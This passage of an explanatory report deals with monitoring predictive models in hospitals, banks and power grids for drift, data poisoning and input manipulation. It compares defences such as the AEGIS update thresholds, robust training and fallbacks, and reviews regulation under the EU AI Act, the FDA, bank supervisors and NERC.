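Only true outcomes can show whether a model has lost accuracy, and they arrive late and often in small numbers. If a hospital has 20 sepsis cases a month and its model finds 80 per cent of them on average, the sensitivity it measures in a given month will often be 70 or 90 per cent by chance alone. Davis and colleagues warn that small hospitals may be unable to tell drift from noise, and suggest that they pool their data through existing networks for exchanging health records. They also list as unanswered whether a hospital should update a model whose inputs have changed but whose performance has not.

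Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator* that input tests can give a useful warning. They used records of 239,246 admissions to Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2008 and 2019. They trained models for each of the 12 years to predict which patients would die in hospital, then tested every model on every year. Separately, they compared the yearly distributions of the data.

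Both comparisons split the years into two groups, with the break around 2014 or 2015. In 2015, American hospitals switched from a diagnosis coding system with about 13,000 codes to one with about 68,000. Models generally did best on data from the same side of the change as their training data. The break remained even though the researchers had merged the codes into a few dozen broad categories that covered both systems. The death rate was stable, so it cannot explain the break.

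This supports monitoring inputs, but the study covers essentially one event. Fernández-Narro and colleagues report that the match between the two groupings was statistically significant for nearly every measure of accuracy. Their test treats the 12 years as independent, but neighbouring years resemble each other, so it probably overstates the strength of the link. The hospital also altered admission dates to protect privacy, so a record may be a year out. The most important limitation is that hospitals already knew the codes had changed, so the study does not show how well the method would detect an unannounced change, or how many harmless changes it would flag.

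### AEGIS and its thresholds

A monitoring system also needs rules for acting on its results. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) proposes such rules for medical models that developers retrain regularly. Each time new data arrive, the system trains a candidate model and tests it on a fixed group of reference patients whose records it never uses for training. It also calculates a drift score, the share of monitored features whose distribution has changed according to the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Because the system tests many features at once, it applies a stricter significance threshold to each.

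They tested the rules on a sepsis model, with 34 monitored features and 4,067 reference patients. The table below lists the main thresholds, and the first row that applies determines what happens. Specificity is the share of patients without sepsis whom the model does not flag.

| Result for the candidate model | Decision |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity below 0.65 | Reject |
| Sensitivity below 0.66, specificity below 0.60, or sensitivity more than 0.015 below that of the first approved model | Clinicians review it |
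| Drift score between 0.30 and 0.70 | Approve with extra monitoring |
| None of these | Approve |

A separate alarm goes off if the sensitivity of the model already in use falls below 0.65 on the new patients or well below its earlier level, or if the drift score exceeds 0.90. A hospital can therefore learn of a problem with its current model even when the candidate model is fine.

Afdideh and colleagues ran 11 rounds. The initial model and the first five updates passed. They designed the later rounds to trigger each possible decision, and every round worked as designed. In the last round, they added 25,000 records with many false labels and heavy random noise. The candidate's sensitivity fell to 0.43, the system rejected it, and the alarm also went off for the existing model. These rounds show that the software follows its rules, but not that it would catch an unplanned problem.

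A test on real differences between two hospitals is more informative. The researchers drew batches of patients from the hospital that supplied the training data and from another hospital, and calculated the drift score for each batch.

| Patients per batch | Average drift score, other hospital | Share of its batches scoring 0.30 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.04 | 0% |
| 100 | 0.15 | 0% |
| 200 | 0.27 | 11% |
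| 500 | 0.40 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.54 | 100% |

No batch from the original hospital reached 0.30. The difference between the hospitals was the same in every row, and only the number of patients changed. Smaller differences become statistically significant in larger batches, so a small batch needs a larger difference to reach the same threshold. An intensive care unit that admits ten patients a day would need 50 days to collect 500. With 100 patients, the scores from the two hospitals did not overlap, so a lower threshold would have distinguished them after ten days.

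Under the rules, a drift score of 0.80 falls between the range for extra monitoring and the threshold for the alarm, so a batch in which 80 per cent of features have changed can get less scrutiny than one in which 40 per cent have. Afdideh and colleagues left this gap to stop the system switching back and forth between the two responses, but a single boundary with a delay would do that without a gap.

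In one round, the full system sent a candidate for review because its sensitivity of 0.702 was 0.021 below that of the first approved model. In the next, it approved a candidate with a sensitivity of 0.697, having skipped the comparison because the alarm was on for the model in use. There may be good reasons to replace a failing model quickly, but a clinician ought to see such decisions.

Decisions based on small margins can also change easily. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the reference patients, only 59 per cent of the samples led to the same decision to send the first of these candidates for review. They call all their thresholds illustrative and recommend statistical margins of error for hospitals with less data.

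### Retraining and rollback

Retraining is the usual remedy for drift. It improved the Boston sepsis model but did not restore all the lost accuracy. However, Davis and colleagues point out that the licence for a commercial model may forbid a hospital to recalibrate or retrain it. The hospital can then only wait for the supplier's next version or switch the model off.

Retraining also lets new data change the model, and an attacker may have supplied some of that data. In the AEGIS experiment, the rules applied only to the model, so a rejected batch stayed in the training pool. After the last round, the 25,000 corrupted records made up 51 per cent of the pool, and the next candidate would have learned from them again. The general design calls for experts to review new records before they enter the pool, and a hospital that used it would need to enforce that step. It would also need a way to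 remove a batch later, which is much easier with a log of each record's source.

Held-out reference data protect against updates that damage the model generally. They work best when every version is compared with the same fixed standard. If each new version may be up to 0.01 less sensitive than the last, ten updates can reduce sensitivity by 0.10 without breaking the rule. AEGIS compares each candidate with the first approved model, so two successive losses of 0.01 would exceed its limit of 0.015, whether they came from drift or gradual data poisoning.

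A drawback of a fixed reference group is that it becomes outdated. Afdideh and colleagues also tested AEGIS on software that outlines brain tumours on scans. The reference patients had all been treated, while the later training batches came from patients who had not yet had surgery. As the software learned from these scans, its overlap with experts' outlines on the incoming batches rose from 0.84 to 0.93 (1 would be a perfect match). On the reference patients, it fell from a peak of 0.74 to 0.70, and AEGIS rejected five updates in a row. Those rejections were right for a hospital that mostly scans treated patients, but they would have denied a better model to one that mostly scans patients before surgery.

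Targeted poisoning may pass any such test, because the reference group may contain few or none of the cases the attacker chose. Afdideh and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest running older approved versions in the background, so that staff can investigate if the new version suddenly disagrees with them about one kind of patient. The idea is sensible, but they have not tested it, and an update that corrects real drift will also disagree with older versions.

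Staged release limits the damage from faults that tests miss. The developer first runs the new version alongside the old one without acting on its predictions, then uses it for a small share of decisions, and later for all of them. If a lender uses a faulty model for 5 per cent of its applications for a month, the fault causes a twentieth of the bad loans it would have caused across all applications that month. But defaults take longer than a month to appear, so the trial may end before the lender can detect the fault.

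Rollback means returning to an earlier version of the model. It is quick if the developer has kept that version together with its data and settings, and it works well against a poisoned update or a software error. It makes things worse when the problem is drift, because the older model fits current conditions less well. It also fails when both the new and the old model are unreliable, as in the last round of the AEGIS experiment.

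### Training that discounts outliers

Robust training is meant to produce a good model from a partly corrupted dataset without first finding every false record. Ordinary regression minimises the sum of squared errors, so a few huge errors can dominate the result. If demand on four similar days was 990, 1,000, 1,000 and 1,010 megawatts, and an attacker adds a fifth record of 1,500, the average rises from 1,000 to 1,100.

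Song and Wang developed a method that limits this influence. If r is the gap between a recorded demand and the model's estimate, and c is a threshold, their method amounts to minimising the sum of

r²/2 when |r| ≤ c, and c² − c⁴/(2r²) when |r| > c

Below the threshold, this is ordinary regression. Above it, the penalty levels off, so making a false record more extreme hardly changes the model. A record's influence on the model is the slope of its penalty, which is r below the threshold and c⁴/r³ above it, where r is how far the record is off and c is the threshold. With a threshold of 300 megawatts, a record that is off by 300 has an influence of 300, one that is off by 600 has an influence of 37.5, and one that is off by 3,000 has an influence of 0.3, compared with 3,000 in ordinary regression.

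They trained a two-stage version on hourly demand in New England from 2013 and 2014 and tested it on data from 2015. The simulated attacker picked hours at random, as many as 80 per cent of them in some tests, and raised or lowered the recorded demand by varying percentages.

Song and Wang report that their method made forecasts substantially more accurate under attack than ordinary regression. On clean data, the two methods had almost the same mean absolute percentage error, averaging about 4 per cent across ten areas. The paper is an unfinished preprint with a placeholder for its conclusion, and nobody appears to have repeated the work.

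The attack was also relatively easy to defend against, because random changes of different sizes make the false records inconsistent with one another, while the unaltered ones remain consistent. A method can therefore still work when most of the data are false. An attacker who lowered every record by the same 10 per cent would leave no apparent outliers. An attacker who altered only the records for the coldest hours would need to change few of them, and would damage the forecast when power is scarce.

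Discounting outliers can also discard accurate data. The hours of a storm like Elliott would be among the most unusual in any demand record, and a robust method might treat them as errors, even though PJM's forecasters would want to give them extra weight.

Robust fitting cannot protect against input manipulation either. In the attack on power restoration that Chao and colleagues simulated, the training data were clean and the attacker altered the weather data after training.

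### Adversarial training

Adversarial training prepares a model for manipulated inputs. During training, the developer repeatedly looks for the small change to each input that would cause the largest error, and then adjusts the model to do well even after that change:

minimise over w: E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(f(x + δ; w), y) ]

Here w stands for the model's parameters, x for the input, y for the true outcome, δ for the attacker's change and ε for the largest change the developer plans for. Searching for the worst δ makes training much slower.

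It usually also sacrifices some accuracy when there is no attack, because the model learns to rely less on any input that an attacker could change. Suppose a utility combines two demand forecasts with unrelated errors. One uses the weather and is typically off by 2 per cent. The other uses last week's demand and is typically off by 5 per cent. An attacker can shift the weather-based forecast by 10 per cent but cannot change the other.

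| Weight on the weather-based forecast | Typical error without an attack | Shift an attacker can cause |
|---|---|---|
| 86% | 1.9% | 8.6% |
| 50% | 2.7% | 5.0% |
| 0% | 5.0% | 0% |

The mixture in the first row is the most accurate on ordinary days. Moving to equal weights reduces the attacker's effect by about two-fifths but raises the everyday error by nearly half. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how likely an attack is, which nobody knows. The utility could instead keep the accurate mixture and switch to equal weights when a check on the weather data fails.

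Adversarial training protects a model only against the kinds and sizes of change that the developer included in training. It also suits weather models poorly, because they have to respond to small differences in their inputs.

### Fallback

An operator who no longer trusts a prediction needs a replacement for it. The joint sheet recommends combining several distinct models, so that poisoned data may affect only some of them. Taking the middle forecast is safer than taking the average. If three models forecast demand of 8,100, 8,900 and 9,050 megawatts and the first is wrong, the average is 8,683 and the middle value is 8,900. But if the second model uses the same falsified weather feed as the first and forecasts 8,150, the middle value drops to 8,150 and the unaffected third model appears to be the faulty one.

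A simple fallback can be good enough when a model loses accuracy. Afdideh and colleagues chose their minimum sensitivity of 0.65 because published reviews report about that figure for the standard early-warning scores hospitals already use. A sepsis model with lower sensitivity may be no better at finding cases than the score it replaced, and the hospital can go back to that score.

A grid operator can also keep the forecast and widen the safety margin. Suppose that extra reserve costs $100,000 for a day and a shortage would cost $10 million. The reserve is worth buying if it has a more than 1 per cent chance of preventing a shortage. Even if 20 out of 21 warnings were harmless, buying the reserve after every warning would cost less than ignoring them all. Before Elliott, the Southwest Power Pool similarly started power stations early because it knew that its forecasts could be badly wrong.

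The last resort is a human decision, which works only if people notice that the model is wrong. Davis and colleagues say that users may spot a failing tool before any monitoring system does, but they do not test this claim. Two cases partly support it. In 2020, nurses at Michigan complained about the flood of sepsis alerts, and the hospital paused the alerts. Staff at ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, found that new software was counting the holidays twice. In both cases, staff could see the error in their everyday work and had other information to judge it by.

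People did much worse when they had only the false data, as with the radiologists who read altered CT scans. Experience can also mislead, as it did when PJM's forecasters expected an ordinary Christmas Eve. A missed sepsis case is harder to notice than a false alarm because no alert prompts anyone to check.

A human fallback is more reliable if the system's operator gives staff a second source of information and tells them when an automatic check has failed. Staff also need enough time to act. A doctor can re-examine a patient within minutes, but if a grid operator discovers at noon that the day's demand forecast was too low, a power station that takes 24 hours to start cannot help that day.

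### Which defences work against which causes

The table rates each defence against the four causes. The ratings are judgements based on the evidence above, and few of these defences have been tested in a working grid, bank or hospital.

| Defence | Drift | Data poisoning | Input manipulation | Broken feeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hashes, signatures and logs | No help | Expose later changes, but not records that were false from the start | Expose changes in transit, but not a false reading at the source | Expose damaged files, but not a change of units by the supplier |
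| Plausibility limits and comparison of sources | Little help, and may reject genuine extremes | Catch crude false records | Catch large changes, but often miss small ones | Often effective |
| Tests for changed inputs | Detect new kinds of input, but not a new relation to the outcome | Catch only widespread changes | Catch only large or widespread changes | Effective when many values change |
| Comparison with true outcomes | Effective but late | Catches general damage, but can miss a few chosen cases | Catches general damage, but can miss a few chosen cases | Effective but late |
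| Retraining, with reference data and rollback | Retraining can restore accuracy, but rollback cannot | Retraining can admit poison; reference data and rollback limit general damage | Little help | Little help until someone repairs the feed |
| Robust training | No help, and may discount rare events | Effective if the false records are scattered | No help | Reduces the effect of faulty past records |
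| Adversarial training | No help | Little help | Reduces the effect of small changes, at some cost in accuracy | Little help |
| Fallback | Limits harm if it does not rely on the same past | Limits harm if it does not use the same training data | Limits harm if it uses another source | Limits harm if it uses another feed |

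## Legal and supervisory duties to keep predictions accurate

Few laws require anyone to use these defences or to keep a model accurate after its release. The European Union's AI Act contains the broadest duty, but that duty had not yet taken effect in late 2026. In the United States, medical regulators focus on changes to a model, bank supervisors offer guidance that they do not enforce directly, and grid regulators set no limit on forecast errors.

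### Article 15 of the AI Act

The AI Act has been in force since August 2024, though its provisions take effect in stages. Its strictest duties concern "high-risk" systems. Most of these duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name, rather than on the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, the main provision on accuracy, requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle (European Commission, *Article 15*). A model that becomes much less accurate over time does not meet the consistency requirement, although the article doesn't use the word "drift".

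Article 15 requires the provider to declare in the instructions the system's accuracy and the measures used, but it sets no minimum accuracy. A hospital could compare the declared figure with its own results, but the figure could still be misleading. The provider of a sepsis model could truthfully declare an AUC that included predictions made after treatment had begun, unless a technical standard specified which predictions to count.

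The system must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and the article gives backups and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this. A separate paragraph on cybersecurity covers attacks. It requires providers, where appropriate, to take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components and inputs designed to cause mistakes.

Providers of systems that continue to learn after release must also reduce, as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. This rule would clearly cover a sepsis model that updated itself on patients its own alerts had saved. It is less clear whether the rule covers a model that stays fixed until its developer retrains it once a year, although the same loop can occur.

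The Act also imposes duties after a system is released. The provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life (Article 72) and report serious incidents to the authorities (Article 73). Deployers must monitor the system and tell the provider if they find a serious problem (Article 26).

### Which systems count as high-risk

The Act's rules for high-risk systems cover the uses listed in Annex III, which include scoring people's creditworthiness and protecting critical infrastructure. They also cover products that already need safety certification by an outside body, including many medical devices. The table applies these rules to the kinds of model in the earlier cases.

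| Type of model | Status | Date of Article 15 duties |
|---|---|---|
| Credit score for an individual | High-risk | 2 December 2027 |
| Detection of financial fraud | Exempt from the credit category | None |
| Sepsis or scan-reading software that needs outside certification | High-risk | 2 August 2028 |
| Detection of anomalies in data on grid stability | High-risk in draft guidelines | 2 December 2027 |
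| Electricity demand forecast, with separate safety functions | Not high-risk in draft guidelines | None |
| Share-price, house-price or weather forecast | Not a listed use | None |

The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 interpret the infrastructure category narrowly. According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a summary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, a system qualifies only if it directly protects the physical infrastructure and its user is an officially designated "critical entity". A system that forecasts demand to optimise a grid doesn't qualify if other systems handle the core safety functions.

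This is reasonable for a forecast that only saves fuel, but the simulated attack on Swiss demand forecasts shows that a forecast can also determine whether enough generators are running. The final law leaves some room to argue that such a forecast is high-risk. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, a system used only for optimisation is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A grid operator would reply that its reserves and emergency procedures prevent that danger, but the strength of this argument depends on the size of the reserves.

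The draft guidelines also exclude systems used only for cybersecurity, so a program that looks for hackers in grid data is not high-risk, even though one that looks for signs of instability in the same data can be.

### The postponement to 2027 and 2028

The duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026 for Annex III uses and August 2027 for regulated products. The Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028. Its stated reasons are that technical standards were late and many countries had not set up the authorities needed to enforce the rules. The Omnibus did not postpone the part of the Act that contains Articles 72 and 73. But these articles concern high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying those systems start only on the later dates, so in practice the duties in both articles will probably start then too.

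Guidance is also late. The Commission consulted on draft guidance about incident reports in September 2025 but had not published a final version when the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* appeared in 2026. The Commission's guidance on monitoring plans is due by September 2027, three months before the duties of credit score providers begin.

A system already on the market before the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed. The exemption gives providers a reason not to update old models. If retraining counts as a significant design change, a supplier that retrains a lender's model in 2028 to correct drift must meet all the new requirements, but could avoid them by letting the model get worse. The Omnibus does not specify whether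 ordinary retraining counts.

The Commission could also narrow the AI Act's duties for medical devices before they start. It must specify by August 2027 where existing product law already gives equal protection, and can then limit the corresponding duties, including those in Article 15.

A provider that breaches its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies the limit is the lower of the two, and the Omnibus extends this rule to medium-sized companies. Under it, the maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €100 million drops from €15 million to €3 million.

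### Change plans for medical software in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 1,500 medical devices that use machine learning by June 2026, according to Afdideh and colleagues. Manufacturers normally lock the model before release, because a significant change may require a new submission to the FDA. Locking prevents training on new data from making the model worse, but it also prevents the model from adapting to new patients.

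The FDA addresses this problem with predetermined change control plans. In the plan, the manufacturer describes which changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what results the changes must achieve. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another submission. The FDA issued its current guidance on these plans in August 2025.

In a 2019 discussion paper that introduced an early form of the idea, the FDA gave the example of software that warns of instability in intensive care patients. The manufacturer plans to retrain the software on new data to reduce false alarms without losing sensitivity. If the new version passes the agreed tests, the manufacturer can release it. If the manufacturer also wants to claim that the software predicts instability 15 minutes ahead, it has to go back to the FDA, because the plan did not cover that claim.

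A change plan lets a manufacturer correct drift but does not require it to look for drift. The conditions attached to each device determine whether anyone must measure its accuracy in use. The plans also apply only to software that the FDA reviews as a medical device.

The reporting rules are poorly suited to gradual losses of accuracy. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that could cause them, but drift is not an adverse event, so they do not have to report it. In the Boston example, nobody could tell from one missed sepsis case whether the model would also have missed it when new. Afdideh and colleagues cite a review of 943 reports made under these rules on 823 AI devices between 2010 and 2023, which judged the system insufficient for assessing the devices' safety.

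In September 2025 the FDA requested public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. It asked which measures and data sources to use, what should trigger a closer look and how to respond to a decline. The FDA said it was not proposing new requirements. More than a year later, Afdideh and colleagues wrote that current frameworks had no systematic response to drift.

They also point out that the EU has no real equivalent of the FDA's plans. The AI Act lets providers make changes they described in advance without a new assessment, but it remains unclear what counts as a "substantial modification", and manufacturers must also comply with the EU's medical device law. That law can help detect drift because manufacturers must report a statistically significant rise in certain less serious incidents, even if no single incident would require a report. This works only if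 hospitals recognise the errors and tell the manufacturer.

### Validation, monitoring and challenge in banks

On 17 April 2026, American bank supervisors replaced their 2011 guidance on models with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies. They also withdrew 1997 examination guidance on credit-scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

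The new guidance keeps the three main practices that banks developed under the old guidance. A model that predicts loan defaults can illustrate them.

- Validation is a check of whether the model works and where its limits lie, normally before its first use. A validator might test it on loans from a year that the developers did not use, and ask whether its assumptions make sense.
- Monitoring continues after release. If the model predicts that 2 per cent of borrowers will default and 3 per cent do, staff have to decide whether to recalibrate it, rebuild it or adjust its results by hand.
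- Effective challenge means criticism by experts who are independent of the developers and have enough authority to get the model changed.

During the pandemic, monitoring defaults alone would have been too slow, because payment holidays delayed them. An independent expert could have asked in the first month whether "no missed payment" still meant the same thing as in the training data. Independent challenge is also useful for manual adjustments, which the guidance accepts as one response to a failing model. Zillow was not a bank, but its alleged manual adjustments show the danger of leaving such changes to managers with purchasing targets.

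The guidance covers models bought from suppliers, even if the supplier keeps the code secret. Under the guidance, banks should also consider risks from several models that rely on the same data or assumptions. However, this applies only to a bank's own models, and a bank cannot see whether its competitors' models share its errors.

The guidance's main weakness is enforcement, since it states that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". Supervisors can still act if poor management of models leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. If a bank stopped monitoring a credit model, supervisors might therefore not object until the consequences were serious. The guidance is also aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and excludes generative AI and AI agents. KPMG (2026) reports that the agencies plan to request information about AI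 models, including those two kinds.

The Bank of England's principles on model risk, in effect since May 2024, are similar but give supervisors a firmer basis for criticism. They apply to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. A named senior manager must take responsibility for the bank's approach to model risk. Other principles cover keeping an inventory of models, developing and using them, validating them independently, and responding to poor performance, for example by restricting a model's use. The principles are supervisory expectations, not law, but a supervisor is likely to object if a bank ignores them.

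### Grid forecasts and other infrastructure

NERC's standards are mandatory for North American grid operators, who can face large fines for breaking them. Operators must analyse whether the next day's plan will keep the grid within its limits, taking expected demand into account. But the standards set no maximum error for the demand forecast and no test that a machine-learning model must pass. PJM therefore broke no limit on accuracy when its forecast for Christmas Eve 2022 was more than 7 per cent too low.

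Another standard, on demand data for long-term planning, lets planners request a comparison of the previous year's forecast and actual peaks. This checks the accuracy of forecasts for years ahead, but would not detect a bad model in the week before a storm. Operators must also report large cases of load shedding, but these reports cover the power cut and need not include forecast errors that the reserves absorb.

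The cybersecurity standards are stricter but may not cover the forecasting model. They apply mainly to computers whose failure or misuse would harm the grid within 15 minutes. A false day-ahead forecast can leave the grid short of power many hours later, so an operator could reasonably decide that the rules don't cover the forecasting program. They are even less likely to cover the weather company that supplies its data.

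Voluntary advice goes further. In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia and several allied countries published principles for using AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. The agencies advise operators to understand the risks of AI, use it only where the benefits justify those risks, test and govern it, keep human oversight, and make sure systems can fail safely. Like the joint sheet of May 2025, the principles cover drift as well as attacks.

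It is hard to decide how much infrastructure operators should spend on such precautions, because the US government has not measured the risks well. In December 2024 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the first assessments of AI risk for each infrastructure sector. None of them measured both the size of the possible harm and its probability. Both are needed because a 1 per cent chance of losing $100 million and a 50 per cent chance of losing $2 million have the same expected cost but may call for different defences. The GAO told the Department of Homeland Security to improve its instructions to the agencies that write the assessments, and the department agreed.

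### Three questions about each regime

The table shows whether each regime requires anyone to measure accuracy in use, requires drops in accuracy to be reported to an authority, and treats drift the same way as an attack.

| Regime | Accuracy measured in use? | Fall in accuracy reported? | Drift treated like an attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (not yet in effect) | Yes, by the provider | Only if it leads to a serious incident | Both covered, under separate requirements |
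| FDA rules | Only if the device's authorisation requires it | Only if it leads to a reportable injury or malfunction | No, connected devices have specific security duties |
| US bank guidance | Recommended | No | It deals mainly with ordinary model failure |
| Bank of England principles | Expected | No fixed trigger | They deal mainly with ordinary model failure |
| NERC standards | Only limited comparisons for long-term planning | No, but large load shedding is | No, only security has detailed rules |
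| Joint principles of December 2025 | Recommended | No | Both named as risks |

The biggest gap in these regimes is that none requires an operator to report a fall in accuracy simply because it is large. An authority therefore learns about a failing model after it has hurt someone, if anyone connects the harm to the model. Because many falls are due to chance, it would be better to require a report only when a fall is too large to be chance and big enough to change decisions, such as when a sepsis model becomes less sensitive than the simple score it replaced. If several hospitals reported such a fall in the same month, the regulator could warn the others before they had to find the fault themselves.

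Having separate rules for drift and attacks matters less if one team checks for both. The Omnibus may make that harder, because it allows some AI systems that meet the EU's general cybersecurity law for digital products to count as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15. This avoids duplicate paperwork, but a company could then leave poisoning to its security department and accuracy to its data scientists.

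### Objections on cost and slower updates

Companies object that these duties cost too much. Monitoring requires staff, records of actual outcomes and sometimes outside assessors, and much of the cost is the same for a small company as for a large one. The EU partly accepted this objection in the Omnibus, saying that missing standards had made compliance more burdensome than expected and allowing simpler documentation for companies with up to about 750 employees. US supervisors similarly exclude most smaller banks from their guidance.

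Patients and borrowers face the same errors whatever the size of the company, so it makes more sense to vary the duty with the harm a model can do than to exempt small organisations. The US bank guidance takes the harm-based approach for individual models, recommending closer checks on those that affect important decisions.

The stronger objection is that approval rules can keep a bad model in use while a better one is under review. Suppose an update to a sepsis model would find two more cases a month. A six-month review would then lead to 12 missed cases. If one update in 20 is faulty and would cause 100 missed cases before anyone noticed, a review that catches every fault prevents five missed cases per update on average, so the six-month review does more harm than good. A two-month review would lead to four missed cases and be slightly worthwhile.

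These numbers are invented, but they show why the speed of a review matters as much as its strictness. Change plans are the best reply to the objection, because the regulator does most of its review before the update is needed, but they cannot cover a change that nobody foresaw, such as a pandemic. The US bank guidance lets a bank use a model in urgent cases before validation is complete, if it tells users about the limits and watches the results more closely. A medical regulator could allow something similar for a small group of patients, with the old model still running alongside.
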